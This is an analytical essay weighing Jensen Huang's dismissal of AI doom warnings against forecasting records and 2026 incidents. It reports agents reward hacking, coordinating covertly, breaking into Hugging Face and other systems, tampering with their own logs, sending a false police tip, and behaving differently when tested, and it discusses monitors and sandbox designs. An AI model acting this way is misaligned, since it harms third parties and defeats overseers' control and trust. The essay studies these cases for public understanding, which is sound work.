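General-purpose models are quickly catching up with radiologists on harder cases. CRASH Lab, a research group at Ashoka University in India, built a deliberately difficult test on which radiologists scored 83%. In September 2025 the best model scored about 30%. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% two months later, above the trainees' 45%.

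The group's second test had 200 hard cases and 16 models. The best model was nearly as accurate as the radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. But the main score also deducted points for confident mistakes, and on that measure the radiologists got 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model 758. So AI is still considerably worse than radiologists at recognizing when it might be wrong.

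Hinton's prediction was wrong after five years but nearly right after ten. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet 新智元 announced in one headline both that Hinton was wrong and that the world's first expert-level, general-purpose AI for medical images had arrived (*Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了*, 2026).

Huang thinks the technology is even better than these tests show. On Lex Fridman's podcast, he said that the people who expected AI to take over reading scans "were absolutely right", and that computer vision is "completely superhuman", according to notes by the engineer Glenn Lockwood. He thought they were wrong about jobs, because the number of radiologists grew anyway. He made the same distinction to Klein. In 冷眸's account, he said that reading scans is one of a radiologist's tasks, while the purpose of the job is to find out what is wrong with the patient.

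This makes radiology an odd choice of example. By Huang's own account, Hinton was right about AI and wrong about hospitals.

Hinton gave a similar account to the New York Times in May 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong on timing but not direction. His claim that he meant only image analysis is a little convenient, since "stop training radiologists" is plainly advice about the whole job.

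### From jobs to catastrophe

Mousa gives several reasons why the jobs survived. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images. Regulators ask much more of software that works without a doctor, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover it. Faster scanning also leads doctors to order more scans. Imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, while American hospitals were switching from film to digital images.

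These are good reasons to distrust anyone who assumes a job will disappear because AI can do the task, and Huang is right to raise them against forecasts of mass unemployment. They have much less bearing on catastrophe, because nearly all of them depend on what people choose to buy, insure or permit, and AI agents can act without approval or insurance, as they did when they broke into Hugging Face.

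One of Mousa's points does apply to the doomsday warnings. Medical AI tends to do worse in a working hospital than on a test, because real scans can be blurred, unusual, or from a different machine. An AI that tried to seize control of real infrastructure would also meet conditions it had not trained on, so test scores may well exaggerate how dangerous a model is, which somewhat supports Huang's criticism.

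Hinton's prediction about radiology is not enough to judge his record. He spent decades working on neural networks that learn language without a dictionary or any other linguistic knowledge supplied by people. Today's language models learn this way, as Wright (2026) describes. Hinton was right about this, and it was a bigger prediction than the one about radiology.

In 2016 he was an AI enthusiast, not a "doomer". The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* recounts that he went on to urge doctors to embrace AI. He expected too much of a new technology too soon, as people who sell the technology are also prone to do.

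### Most forecasts of AI were too low

A fairer test would score many forecasts by many people. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), did this for the previous 18 months. It found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group that mostly expected too much, though not by much. What they said would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

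| Who predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (median, December 2024) | AI solves a major open maths problem around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters | By the end of 2026, AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time | April 2026 |
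| Most forecasters | People use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Todd (from August 2025) | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard maths, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd (from August 2025) | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

(The three hours are the time a skilled person would need for the task.)

Todd is not a neutral scorer, because he chose the forecasts, several of them are his own, and in March 2025 he argued that AI as capable as people might well arrive by 2030. But he also marks down his own forecasts. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open maths problem by the end of 2027, and his forecasts on the two tests in the table were far too low, although higher than most people's.

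Forecasters did much better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. As in radiology, but on a larger scale, AI's abilities arrived early and the jobs are still there.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, is awkward for Huang. One of its two endings is human extinction, and he would presumably call its authors "doomers". Yet Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts of the period, because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described, by its authors' own calculation. It underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

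Correctly predicting how fast AI would improve doesn't show that the warnings about its danger are right. Todd's results could even count against the warnings. AI became capable much sooner than most people expected, and the rogue agents have so far caused some break-ins and a lot of embarrassment. Someone who learned in 2019 what the models of 2026 could do might reasonably have expected worse. How much this should reassure anyone depends on whether the danger grows steadily with ability or appears only past some threshold, such as the point at which AI can improve itself without help. Coxon and others fear that there is such a threshold. They may be right, but their view is very hard to check because nobody has reached that point.

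### Warnings that came to nothing

GPT-2 would have been a better example for Huang than radiology. OpenAI announced the language model, which was far weaker than current ones, in February 2019. It held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI, helped create the model. OpenAI released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

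OpenAI was taking a precaution against misuse and had not predicted the end of the world. Still, many people remember it as a company that thought its model was too dangerous to release, and they remember that nothing happened. It is understandable that they would listen less carefully to the next warning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a closer fit. He has argued for more than twenty years that AI will probably kill everyone, and few people have done more to spread the idea. In 1999, aged about 20, he argued that nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and would by default wipe out humanity. That was a doomsday prediction with a date, and it failed. It seems fair to trust his forecasts a bit less because of it, though perhaps not to hold him to everything he believed at 20.

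People often defend failed warnings by arguing that the warning prevented the disaster. Before the year 2000, programmers spent years and enormous sums correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year, and on 1 January very little broke. But the same defense could be made for any failed warning, so it needs a comparison with people who ignored the warning. Italy and South Korea, for example, prepared much less than the United States did and also had few problems, which suggests that at least some of the American effort was unnecessary.

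OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 does badly on the same test. In August 2019, two young researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, about three months before OpenAI released the original, and no wave of fake news followed. OpenAI's delay probably prevented little harm, though it may have been useful practice for releasing later models, which was part of the company's reason for it.

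### Huang's own predictions

Huang made a prediction of his own in Taipei in October 2017, when he said fully autonomous cars would be on the road within four years. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, so he was right if a service in one city counts. But people still couldn't buy such a car by 2021. Much as with Hinton's prediction, the technology arrived roughly on time and the industry lagged far behind.

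In January 2025 Huang said that very useful quantum computers were probably 15 to 30 years away, and shares in quantum computing companies collapsed. In March he hosted those companies' executives at an Nvidia event so they could explain why he was wrong, and in June he said the technology was reaching an inflection point. He deserves credit for changing his mind in public, but the change also suggests that his original estimate had little basis.

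He has also made forecasts that nobody can score. In a transcript published by The Singju Post, the investor Brad Gerstner reminds him of his prediction that inference, the computing needed to run trained models, would grow a billionfold. Huang replies that he underestimated it. Gerstner mentions no deadline, and without one the forecast can't be proven wrong. Huang also gave no date when he told Klein that AI will create more jobs than it destroys. When Klein asked about companies hiring fewer junior engineers, Huang said to wait two years, for the first graduates who have grown up with AI, so that forecast can be checked in September 2028.

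Huang came closest to Hinton's advice in Dubai in February 2024, when he said that people on stages like his usually say children must learn computer science. He thought it was almost the opposite, because AI would let everybody program in ordinary language. By September 2026 he was telling Klein that it is quite wrong to conclude that the world no longer needs software engineers, whose purpose is to solve problems and not to type code. He can reconcile the two remarks in much the same way that Hinton reconciles his.

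Hinton and Huang have both made bad forecasts. If a few of those disqualified a person, we would have to dismiss Huang's assurance about 2030 along with Hinton's warnings.

### A success that nobody could observe

Unlike a correct forecast about cars, a correct forecast of extinction would leave nobody to credit the forecaster. The record of extinction forecasts, which Huang calls "horrible", would therefore consist entirely of failures whether the danger was large or nil.

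Survival is still evidence, but how much depends on how confident the forecast was. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views, one that AI carries a 10% risk of extinction per decade and the other that it carries none. The chance of an uneventful decade is 0.9 on the first view and 1 on the second. After such a decade, the probability of the first view is:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 47%

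The odds have moved from even to about 47 to 53. The probability of the first view would fall to one in three after roughly 66 uneventful years, and to one in ten after more than 200.

Confident predictions lose much more credibility when they fail. If the first view had put the chance of extinction within the decade at 90%, a decade without extinction would reduce the probability that the view is right from 50% to about 9%. Yudkowsky's prediction about nanotechnology deserves a similar loss of credibility. Hubinger's "more than 10%" does not, because if humanity survives to 2036, he can correctly say that he expected it to.

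Forecasters who worry about extinction can still build a track record by predicting earlier events that people would survive, such as agents escaping from tests or models hiding what they can do. Amodei's botnet warning is one such prediction, but it assumes that the labs don't fix their agents first. If September 2027 passes without such a botnet, he can say that the labs did fix them, and he might be right. That claim would be much easier to judge if he said now what would count as a fix and how often he would expect agents to misbehave in tests without one.

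## Is loss of control an ordinary engineering problem?

Huang sees losing control of AI as an engineering problem like any other. When Klein asked him about the summer's rogue agents, he treated them as faulty software. To fix them, he thinks a lab should find the root cause, correct it, and improve its procedures so that the fault doesn't come back.

Almost everyone in the dispute would agree that loss of control is an engineering problem. Hubinger and Marks work on engineering AI systems that behave well, and presumably think this work is useful. But engineering problems can remain unsolved for decades, as controlled nuclear fusion has since the 1950s. Huang's argument depends on the further claim that this problem is *ordinary*, meaning that engineers can solve it with methods they already have, and before a failure that nobody could repair.

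### Electrical power

Huang described an agent to Klein as software with an objective function, a rule that scores outcomes. The software makes a plan and keeps adjusting it to raise the score. He considers several agents working together to be an example of distributed computing, which is decades old.

Huang objected to the word "relentlessly" when Klein used it to describe how AI systems work. He said that persistence takes willpower, and AI has only electrical power. In 冷眸's account, he added that programmers have long talked of "spawning" and "killing" processes without anyone thinking the processes were alive. He defines intelligence as perceiving the world, reasoning (breaking a problem into simpler parts) and planning a route to a goal, none of which he treats as a kind of wanting.

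Huang saw a containment failure in the Hugging Face incident, since the testers had not properly isolated the agents, and also an alignment failure. According to Dina, he described alignment as telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. This is narrower than the usual meaning of alignment, because a list of forbidden methods covers only those somebody has thought of.

### Four-fifths verification

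Huang's main remedy is verification, which means testing before release that a product does what it should. 董静, in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, quotes him as saying that an unsafe technology is not an advanced one. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most labs put 80% into making their models more capable. He thinks the labs' focus made sense while they were trying to make AI useful, but he expects the balance to flip now that they sell products. He said the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold.

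This proposal is more radical than it sounds. Suppose a lab spends 80 units on capability and 20 on verification. If its budget is fixed, reversing that split means cutting capability work by three-quarters, which would be a form of pacing. If the lab keeps capability at 80, verification has to grow 16-fold, to 320. Huang's tenfold growth would bring it to 200, or about 71% of the total. He presumably expects budgets to grow fast enough that nobody has to cut anything.

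Chip makers verify so much because they can't easily correct a mistake once it is in the silicon. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give slightly wrong answers to some divisions, and replacing the chips cost the company $475 million. Huang's industry therefore has experience making products that have to be right the first time, which probably explains some of his confidence.

But verification compares a product with a specification. Division has an exact right answer, and engineers can sometimes prove that a circuit will give it for every possible input. Nobody has written an exact specification for "help the user and do nothing the user would object to". A lab that spent 80% of its effort on verification would run many more tests and surely catch more faults, but it would not get the kind of assurance that Nvidia gets.

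### The Hugging Face break-in

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

In July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents to test how well several of its models could attack software. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Many had impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken in the intended way (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

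Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 of them used this improvised message board, and about 700 later attacked Hugging Face. They got into its servers on 11 July and obtained a limited amount of private data before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Agents then broke into one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

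The agents did all this to score well on a test. The models write out their reasoning before acting, and this text shows what they were trying to do. They had already worked out the answers, but they predicted that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool that scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for cheating, so the agents could have handed in their answers and got full marks.

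OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts the incident down to four patterns of behaviour and to missing safeguards. The patterns were:

- reward hacking, which means getting the reward for a task without doing the task as intended
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible
- unauthorised communication
- taking on one another's goals

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 were about a fifth of the total but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

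Much of this supports Huang, because a competent safety engineer from another industry would recognise the failures. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards that it uses for customers. It later found that the usual ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could cut a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the same test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though it improved the monitors with hindsight and they may do less well on a new kind of incident. People also missed signs in late May, when an internal team saw one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet.

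A hundredfold improvement is less comforting when there are tens of thousands of agents, though. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would start a break-in, and a lab runs 30,000 agents. It should expect about 30 of them to try. If safeguards cut the rate to one in 100,000, and the agents act independently, the chance that at least one tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^30,000 ≈ 26%

The agents in July influenced one another. Of the 533 active on the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent noted in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. But some other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

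This doesn't fit Huang's account very well. According to 冷眸, he said that an agent with a badly defined objective will naturally take the most direct path to its reward, but these agents took a very indirect one. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's instructions made clear that only the intended solution to the test would count, and the agents put enormous effort into getting around that. The instructions may well have been vaguer about attacking other companies, but many agents still described the attack in their reasoning as unethical and outside their task. Better instructions alone would probably not have stopped them.

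OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training, but its remedies are the ones Huang would choose: stronger isolation, more monitoring, and training that rewards agents for stopping safely when a task is broken. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a review on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company is wrong to think its problem is mostly ordinary. So far the evidence is mixed. The causes that OpenAI has fixed were ordinary, but it has not shown that it can avoid training models that behave like this. The outside investigation can't settle the question, because its agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done anything worse.

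### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems after somebody made a simpler mistake, misconfiguring the tests and connecting them to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four such cases, one more than the company had disclosed in July. In all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access.

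This was almost entirely a failure of containment. At least at first, Claude had every reason to think it was attacking a practice target, and a correctly configured test would have kept the attacks inside the test environment. The case is among the best examples for Huang's view that loss of control is an ordinary engineering problem.

The way Anthropic found the fourth case is less helpful to Huang's argument. The case dated from January 2026, but Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test records missed it. The company found it in August while preparing records for METR, then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Four in 481 million is a tiny rate, but only 9.2 million of those records, about 2%, showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look.

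Anthropic has since built a system that detects in real time when a model tries to escape from a test. The system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also checked recent tests run in its own sandboxes, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case in which a model broke through the boundary to reach something outside.

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists four kinds of further incidents. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data without the required token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get round the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the incidents had minimal impact and were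 much less severe than the earlier break-ins, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

One of the forms was a false tip about an unsolved murder, which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent to the Philadelphia police in July. The police marked it as spam. They called the two months that Anthropic took to notice and report it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

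The problem extends beyond these two companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. Huang would probably agree. According to 虎嗅网, he called at the All-In Summit for root-cause reviews of actual accidents and for outside evaluation of the labs, modeled on financial audits.

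### Why it might not be ordinary

People who think that Huang's methods won't be enough can grant him nearly everything he says about what an agent is. Their argument is roughly:

1. Software can pursue a goal by harmful means without having any will.
2. Testing makes software safe when its failures are visible and repeatable, and an agent's failures may be neither.
3. A capable system may behave differently when it is under test.
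4. Some failures would leave no chance to correct them.
5. So testing and correcting, as engineers usually practise them, may not prevent a catastrophe.

The conclusion says "may", and someone could accept it and still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

### Harm without a will

Huang is right that electricity is not willpower, but his opponents' argument doesn't depend on AI having willpower. OpenAI's report describes a program from about a decade ago that played a boat-racing game. Because the program got points for hitting targets along the course, it learned to go round in circles hitting the same ones, without ever finishing the race.

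*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, is more worrying. Researchers trained an experimental model on real programming tasks that it could cheat on. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model learned to cheat and, without being trained to, also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools. So a fault in how developers score one kind of task can cause behaviour that has little to do with the score.

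Huang would probably answer that the researchers found a fix, and they did. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks, it kept cheating, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. This was an engineering success, but a very strange one that experience with chips or cars would not have led anyone to.

Huang seems to accept the first premise, since he says that an agent will exploit a badly defined objective. His remarks about willpower are a good answer to people who imagine that AI will come to hate us, but few of the researchers he is answering do.

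### Failures that are hard to see or repeat

An engineer investigating a crash usually relies on an accurate record of what happened and, ideally, on being able to reproduce it. Wijk and colleagues had trouble with both. In about 7% of the records they examined, agents had tampered with the log of their own actions. The changes they found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the scorer, never people. But the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler changes. They also could not run the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had made it unavailable even to its own researchers.

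The investigators also had only six days to read about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. So they had to hand most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they admit they might not have noticed if it had.

Other incidents suggest that this will come up again. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic has collected cases in which agents altered records, hid changes to code or mislabelled transcripts. In its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers whether a model inside a company could alter the results of AI safety research, in which case the tests themselves would be wrong.

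Huang could reply that aviation solved a similar problem with flight recorders, which pilots can't edit. This is a good reply when the harm consists of actions that a recorder can capture. A recorder would help much less if an agent's research reached a slightly wrong conclusion, because the log would show the agent doing its job.

### Good behaviour under test

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The software had no will of its own, and Volkswagen's engineers had deliberately written it to do this. An AI model could learn similar behaviour without anyone programming it to, if its training rewards it for looking good to testers.

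Current models can often tell when they are being tested. Anthropic ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through extreme scenarios, including an attempted murder, but declined to publish the full results because the model so often remarked that it was probably being tested. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic said it did not trust the model's behaviour "to be representative". According to Upstox, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, a later and larger model, complied somewhat more with safety expectations when it suspected a test. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that such behaviour has become more common and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

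Anthropic does not think the problem is unmanageable. It said that with better tests, trial releases and methods for examining a model's internal workings, the problem was not keeping it from finding important faults in Opus 4.6. Huang would probably agree, and the Volkswagen case supports him here as well. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and labs can likewise monitor agents in ordinary use.

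The summer's incidents complicate the premise further, because the agents behaved worse in tests. OpenAI had removed safeguards to see what its models could do, and Claude had been told that its targets were simulated. Tests like these may exaggerate how badly a model would treat real customers. But a model that has learned to treat most situations as tests might one day treat a real situation as a test and do real damage, and the Anthropic break-ins were already a mild example of this.

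### No second attempt

After every failure so far, people have been able to investigate and try again. Hugging Face locked the agents out, OpenAI rebuilt its systems, and both companies are still in business. Huang's method works well when people can recover from failures in this way.

His opponents fear a failure they would not survive, such as agents that copy themselves across so many computers that nobody can switch them off. One of the three outside investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. The idea that it might be the last is a guess, and several warnings within a few months suggest, if anything, that more small failures will come before a large one. This is reassuring only if the small failures resemble the large one and the labs respond faster than they did in May.

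Engineers do sometimes build things that have to work the first time. They test every part separately, allow wide margins for error, and delay the launch if something looks wrong. Even so, about half of all missions to Mars have failed. Space agencies can accept that failure rate because they lose only a spacecraft when a mission fails.

Klein reminded Huang that the model that broke into Hugging Face was still experimental, so a rule against shipping unsafe products would not have stopped it. Huang replied that the labs must close if their experiments really can't be contained, and he promised to shut Nvidia down if it ever lost control of its own technology. He therefore accepts that some failures are too dangerous to learn from. But closing the labs in time depends on someone discovering that an experiment can't be contained while it can still be stopped, and OpenAI took nine days to discover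 that its agents had broken into another company's servers.

### When AI improves AI

Recursive self-improvement is the mechanism Coxon and Amodei fear most, and Huang told Klein that it is how computing has always worked. Software helps engineers design a computer, the new computer runs better software, and engineers use that software to design the next one. Something similar happens when an agent reviews a finished task, saves the method that worked and reuses it, or when developers train the next model on what the agent learned. In 冷眸's account, Huang agreed that all this is happening and that the cycle is getting faster.

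He is right that the loop itself is old. The worry is about its speed, and in particular about whether each turn makes the next one quicker. Suppose that developing a new generation of AI takes 12 months, and that each later generation takes a fixed fraction *q* of the time that the previous one took. If *q* is less than 1, the total time for all future generations is:

12 / (1 − *q*) months

If *q* is 0.9, the total is ten years, and if *q* is 0.5, it is two. If *q* is 1, every generation takes a year and progress stays steady, which is roughly how chips improved for decades. No real process could fit infinitely many generations into two years, since experiments and factories take time. But the formula shows why two people who agree that AI is improving AI can still expect very different futures if they assume different values of *q*.

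The history of chips offers Huang some support. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by then as it had in the early 1970s. Those researchers had better computers, but harder problems offset the benefit. Harder problems could also offset the help that AI gives to AI research.

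It doesn't seem to have happened yet. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that it was doubling every seven months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. Models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks, which resemble parts of AI research.

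One would expect the doubling time to shrink if AI were speeding up its own development, but also if companies were spending much more on computing power, which they are. Time horizons measure which tasks AI can do, not how much faster a lab makes progress as a result. That progress also depends on the parts of research that remain slow. So METR's results make a fast loop considerably more plausible but don't establish that one has begun.

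Huang's safeguard against rapid recursive self-improvement is testing before release. He said no company could accept software that might change at any moment, so people will always stop at some point to test it. According to 董静, he also said that Nvidia would never provide computing power to a system that left people out of its evaluation. Testing before release protects customers, but a lab can use a model to build its successor without releasing either, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. To control self-improvement, people would have to check each internal model before it was used to build the next, and keep up as the cycle got shorter.

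### Nvidia's safety platform

Nvidia has turned part of Huang's view into a product, the Open Agent Safety Platform, which is a reference design for computers that run agents. Nvidia's engineers blame the summer's break-ins on a combination of tools, time and ambiguous instructions, and they compare the remedy to the web browser. According to NVIDIA (2026), the internet became safe because browsers isolated each page so that a malicious one could not infect the rest of the computer, not because web developers promised to be good.

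The platform has two main parts. OpenShell is open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox. It denies access by default and grants only the permissions a task needs. It enforces these rules outside the agent's process, and Nvidia says the model's output can't influence them there. Sentry is a watchdog that runs on a separate chip. In Nvidia's full system, this chip sits on the only path between the agent and the model that powers it, so Sentry can record what the agent does and cut the agent off.

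Nvidia's claim that all this could have prevented the Hugging Face hack, which TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026) reports, is plausible, because the agents escaped through a service that OpenAI had left within their reach, and tighter permissions and an independent monitor would have made this much harder. The platform would do less about some of the other failures:

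| Failure | What the platform could do |
|---|---|
| Agents escape from a test | Block most routes, unless the agents find a flaw in the platform or in a service that it allows |
| Agents tamper with the log of their actions | Keep a separate record on hardware outside their sandbox |
| A tester connects a test to the internet by mistake | Help if the tester sets the permissions correctly |
| An agent sends a false report through a website that it has permission to use | Very little, because the action is a permitted one |
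| An agent distorts the safety research that a lab gave it to do | Very little, for the same reason |
| Someone runs a dangerous agent on other equipment | Nothing |

The platform helps almost entirely with containment. It does not change the goals a model has learned, and Nvidia doesn't claim that it does. One of the platform's principles is that labs, businesses and hardware makers share responsibility for safety, which leaves alignment mostly to the labs.

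The comparison with browsers is also less reassuring than Nvidia intends. Browser sandboxes work well, but attackers still get through them, and each year Google fixes several Chrome flaws that are already being exploited. This risk is tolerable because skilled people need a lot of time to find such a flaw. OpenAI's agents found and combined several previously unknown flaws within days, while trying to pass a test.

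## Are the warnings cheap?

When Huang called the warnings "cheap" in Berlin, he could have meant that they are easy to make, that people make them to get into the news, or that nobody who makes them has to give anything up. VnExpress' Vietnamese report on the speech uses the second meaning in its headline, *'Tận thế AI là nỗ lực gây chú ý rẻ tiền'* (2026), which translates roughly as "AI doomsday is a cheap bid for attention".

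None of these would make a warning false. Shouting "there's a car coming" takes no effort, gets attention and has no downside for the person shouting, but pedestrians are still right to get out of the way. Like a bad track record, "cheapness" is at most a reason not to take someone's word, which matters because very few people can check the arguments about AI for themselves.

### Easy words and big audiences

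Coxon's and Hubinger's posts were easy to write. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for a campaign group, Jones (2026) complains that Coxon gave little detail about how AI would wipe people out, and that journalists repeated the round numbers without asking for evidence. This is a fair complaint about the posts.

Seeking headlines is weak evidence of insincerity, because a person who believed in the danger would want as many headlines as a fraud would. Headlines are also hard to get. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with the one Jan Leike wrote when he left OpenAI in May 2024, which made nearly the same complaint and drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", he got about a million views in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within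 days. Someone planning to resign from an AI lab in September to become famous would have had little reason to expect that many views, since Sharma's resignation was the most recent precedent.

Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing. By September at least 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, so Coxon had an audience that already disliked the industry. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for when people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his warning.

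### When free advice is worth having

Huang's charge is more interesting if "cheap" means that the warnings cost nothing to make. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it costs nothing, whether it is true or false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) how much a listener can learn from such a message.

In the standard example of their model, an expert knows how serious a danger is on a scale from 0 to 1. The listener considers every level equally likely and chooses how cautious to be on the same scale. The listener wants caution to equal the danger, while the expert wants it higher by a fixed amount, *b*. For both, the loss is the square of the error, so large errors are much worse than small ones.

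If *b* is zero, the expert has no reason to lie and the listener can believe every word. As *b* grows, the expert is tempted to exaggerate. The listener knows this, so precise claims stop being believable and only vague ones survive. The expert can send at most *N* messages that mean different things, where *N* is the largest whole number for which:

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

If *b* is 0.1, then *N* is 2, and the expert can credibly say only "low" (for a danger below 0.3) or "high" (above it). The listener sets caution at the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An expert who knows the danger is exactly 0.3 wants caution of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so gains nothing by lying. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the listener learns nothing from the expert. The listener can also ignore the expert at any value of *b*, and then the expert has no reason to choose words carefully.

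Hubinger and his audience both want to survive, so their interests are close on the main question. But someone who works on alignment probably wants somewhat more caution than the public would choose if it knew what he knows. If so, listeners should take his "more than 10%" to mean "high" and not read much into the difference between 10% and 20%. Hinton said much the same about his own figure.

A warning that is useful to voters can still be worthless to investors, because a company selling shares wants a high price whatever the truth is. Its statements about how powerful its technology is should hardly affect what investors pay if the company risks nothing by making them.

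### Paying to be believed

People whose interests conflict with the listener's can still make themselves believed by doing something difficult. Michael Spence explained how in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see which applicants are able, but applicants can persuade them with a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get one. If a degree were equally hard for everyone, weak applicants would have as much reason to get one as strong applicants, and employers couldn't use it to distinguish between them.

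Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and that AI executives would issue a warning 90% of the time whether it is or not. After a warning, the chance of serious danger is:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.90 = 10%

The listener has learned nothing. Now suppose that well-informed people would take some costly step, such as giving up a fortune, 60% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. After they take it, the chance is:

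(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%

If they don't take it, the listener's estimate should fall to about 5%. People who cite resignations as evidence of danger rarely mention the reassuring evidence that most employees of AI labs have stayed.

These percentages are invented, and the result is very sensitive to the 10%. Imagine a lab with 1,000 employees, each with a 0.5% chance of resigning in public protest even if AI is perfectly safe. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

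1 − 0.995^1,000 ≈ 99%

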